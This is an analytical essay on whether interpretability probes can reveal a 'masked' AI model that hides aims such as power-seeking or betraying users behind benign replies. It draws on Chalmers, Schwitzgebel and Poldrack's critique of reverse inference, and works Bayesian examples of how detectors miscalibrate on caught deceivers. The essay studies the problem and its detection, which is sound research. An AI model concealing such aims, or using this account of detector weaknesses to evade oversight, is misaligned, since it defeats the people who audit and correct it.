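Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* defends dispositionalism against representationalism. It describes representationalism as the view that a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in the person's thinking. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, calls such accounts "deep" because they identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern of behavior, not with the pattern. On a deep account, different aims could cause two networks to write the same text.

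Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defends a way of interpreting AI systems that uses internal facts. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person, and Chalmers notes that programs like Lewis's have gradually replaced those based on behavior. For a neural network, Chalmers would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The goals and beliefs he would attribute to the network needn't be separate items stored in it, and they needn't be mental states in the full sense, since even a thermostat has a goal in the sense he needs.

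Behavior alone may not settle what a system wants. Chalmers cites a rough principle that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. An assistant that always helps may want to help, or it may want power and believe, in every situation, that helping is the best way to get it. Both combinations of belief and desire lead to the same replies. An interpretationist can prefer the simpler combination or deny that there is a further fact about which one the system has, while a realist will want to know whether the network contains anything that represents power and guides its choices.

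A theory of what gives internal states their content would help. Chalmers divides most such theories into two groups. Information theories hold that a state represents what it correlates with, as some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present. Use theories hold that a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. Chalmers reports a common view that neither kind is complete on its own. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. If a system met both requirements, people who require representations for belief and people who require dispositions would not have much reason to deny that it had beliefs.

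On some information theories, the correlations that count are those that held while the system was evolving or learning. Training history would then be part of what makes a state one kind of goal rather than another, as well as evidence about it. Two networks with identical weights could have different goals because their pasts differ. Schwitzgebel holds that causal history doesn't matter unless the dispositions themselves depend on it. So which theory is right determines whether a training record could reveal a difference between Block's two identical lookup machines, one based on a kind aunt and the other on a scheming one.

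### Establishing the internal fact

The third premise requires more than finding the right concepts. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the complete thought could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. To show that a network has a hidden aim, researchers have to find a goal, but current methods are better at finding concepts and beliefs. This is partly because there is no list of known goals to train a probe on.

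Labels can also mislead. Researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so the direction might reflect a tendency rather than a goal.

Uncertainty about F weakens the argument considerably. Suppose 90% of masked models and 1% of benign ones keep checking for chances to betray the user. If the odds of M start at 1 to 99, knowing for certain that a model makes such checks would raise the probability of M to about 48%. Now suppose the available method gives a positive result for 80% of the models that make these checks and 10% of those that don't. The result will then be positive for 73% of masked models (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 10.7% of benign ones (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1). A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of M by 6.8 instead of 90,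 raising its probability to only about 6%.

### Reasoning backward from brain activity

Neuroscientists have long faced the problem in the fourth premise. In 2006, Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* criticized a habit it calls reverse inference. Researchers see activity in a brain area that earlier studies found active during some mental process, and they conclude that the same process was taking place. For example, one team found more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when the mothers received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

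The conclusion would follow if the area were active only during that process, but most brain areas take part in many processes. Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to measure how much this matters for Broca's area, a region often associated with language.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

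The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so activity there multiplies the odds that language is involved by about 2.3. If the odds start out even, the probability rises from 50% to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong. The factor also varied with the size of the region, from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

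Five years later, a newspaper article used activity in another area, the insula, to argue that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter that insula activity could reflect several mental processes, and that studies of decision making associate it more often with negative emotions than positive ones.

A direction in a network's activations has the same problem as a brain area. Even if it is active in almost every known case of deception, it may be active in many other cases too. Following Poldrack's advice on size would mean looking for narrower signals, such as a direction that responds only when the model misleads its own user.

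Poldrack also recommends looking for behavior that supports the same conclusion as the brain activity. In one study, people considered whether it would be appropriate to push someone off a bridge to save several others. Areas linked to emotion were active, and people who answered "appropriate" took longer, which suggested they had to overcome an emotional reaction. A perfectly masked character behaves the same as a benign one, so its behavior can't provide this kind of support.

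Henson (2006) describes a complementary method, forward inference, which uses differences in brain activity to decide between rival theories. Researchers could give a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether betrayal would go unnoticed. If M implies that the network handles the two requests differently and B implies that it doesn't, recordings of its activity could favor one of them even though the replies are the same. However, a benign assistant might also notice that nobody is watching, just from understanding the situation, so the test would need to look for a difference in how the network chooses its reply.

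### Working the numbers

Suppose 1% of models have a masked character, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of benign models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are masked and 9,900 are benign. The detector flags 90 masked models and 495 benign ones. Since 90 of the 585 flagged models are masked, a flag raises the probability that a model has a masked character from 1% to about 15%.

Now suppose the detector responds to a model's understanding of deception, and therefore flags half of benign models. It still flags 90 masked models, but also 4,950 benign ones, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is masked only to about 1.8%. The detector catches masked characters as often as before, so a high hit rate alone is a poor guide to how likely a flagged model is to be masked.

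In the odds form of Bayes's rule, an alarm from the first detector multiplies the odds of a masked character by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and an alarm from the second multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If two detectors with the first set of rates made their errors independently, alarms from both would multiply the odds by 18 × 18 = 324 and raise the probability of a masked character to about 77%. But if both respond to the same harmless knowledge of deception, they will tend to be wrong about the same models. If they always agree, the second alarm adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 15%.

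### Calibrating on deceivers who were caught

Researchers can measure a hit rate like 90% only on models they know to be deceptive, and none of those studied so far had a perfect mask. Customs officers who study only the smugglers they catch have a similar problem, since the ones who get through may behave differently. Poldrack asks a related question about how the selection of studies for a brain imaging database biases estimates of what activity in a brain area means.

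If the detector catches only 20% of perfect masks, an alarm multiplies the odds of a masked character by 4 instead of 18, raising the probability from 1% to about 4%. The lower hit rate matters even more to an auditor who wants to clear a model, because the absence of an alarm then lowers the probability from 1% to only about 0.8%, compared with about 0.1% at a 90% hit rate. If the detector responds to perfect masks no more often than to benign models, neither an alarm nor its absence changes the odds.

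The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because researchers usually measure it on models they assume are benign. If some of those models have perfect masks, correct detections of them are counted as false alarms. This hardly matters when masked characters are rare, but if they were common, a detector that worked well could appear to give many false alarms.

Researchers might instead calibrate a detector on deceivers that are increasingly hard to catch. If its hit rate stayed near 90% as the deception became rarer and subtler, that would be some reason to expect it to work on perfect masks. But no one could check whether the trend continues that far.

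A linking premise could also come from a theory. If a theory specified which internal conditions make something a goal, researchers could check for those conditions without a collection of known deceivers. Chalmers says that no theory is close to complete, though a partial one for certain systems or attitudes is probably possible. The theory would itself need support, probably from cases where people agree about what a person, animal or machine wants. Many of those judgments rest on behavior, but it needn't be the behavior of the model in question, so the argument wouldn't be circular.

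### Networks without one settled character

The calculations assume that every model is either benign or masked. But a network may not have a single settled character, because fine-tuning may not completely remove the personas it doesn't select.

Chalmers discusses models whose answers change with the wording of a prompt, and suggests that they make different judgments at different times and have no stable belief. Schwitzgebel gives the example of ChatGPT 4.5, which sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs and sometimes declined to choose. Schwitzgebel uses the term "in-between believing" for people in such a state. Aims could be mixed in the same way, so that a network might be sincere in most contexts and partly organized around some other aim in a few, without this ever changing its replies.

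Adding this third possibility can change what an alarm means. Suppose that out of 10,000 models, 9,000 are benign, 100 are masked and 900 have no settled character, and that the detector flags 5% of the benign models, 90% of the masked ones and 60% of those with no settled character.

| Character | Models | Alarms | Share of alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 9,000 | 450 | 42% |
| Masked | 100 | 90 | 8% |
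| None settled | 900 | 540 | 50% |

An alarm still multiplies the odds of a masked character relative to a benign one by 18. But the probability of a masked character is now only about 8%, and the most likely explanation is not one of the original two hypotheses.

If a model's aims vary with context, investigators also have to specify which conversations they are asking about. A probe reading taken while the model helps with code may reveal little about the character that answers when the model is asked about its own shutdown, even if the replies are benign in both cases.
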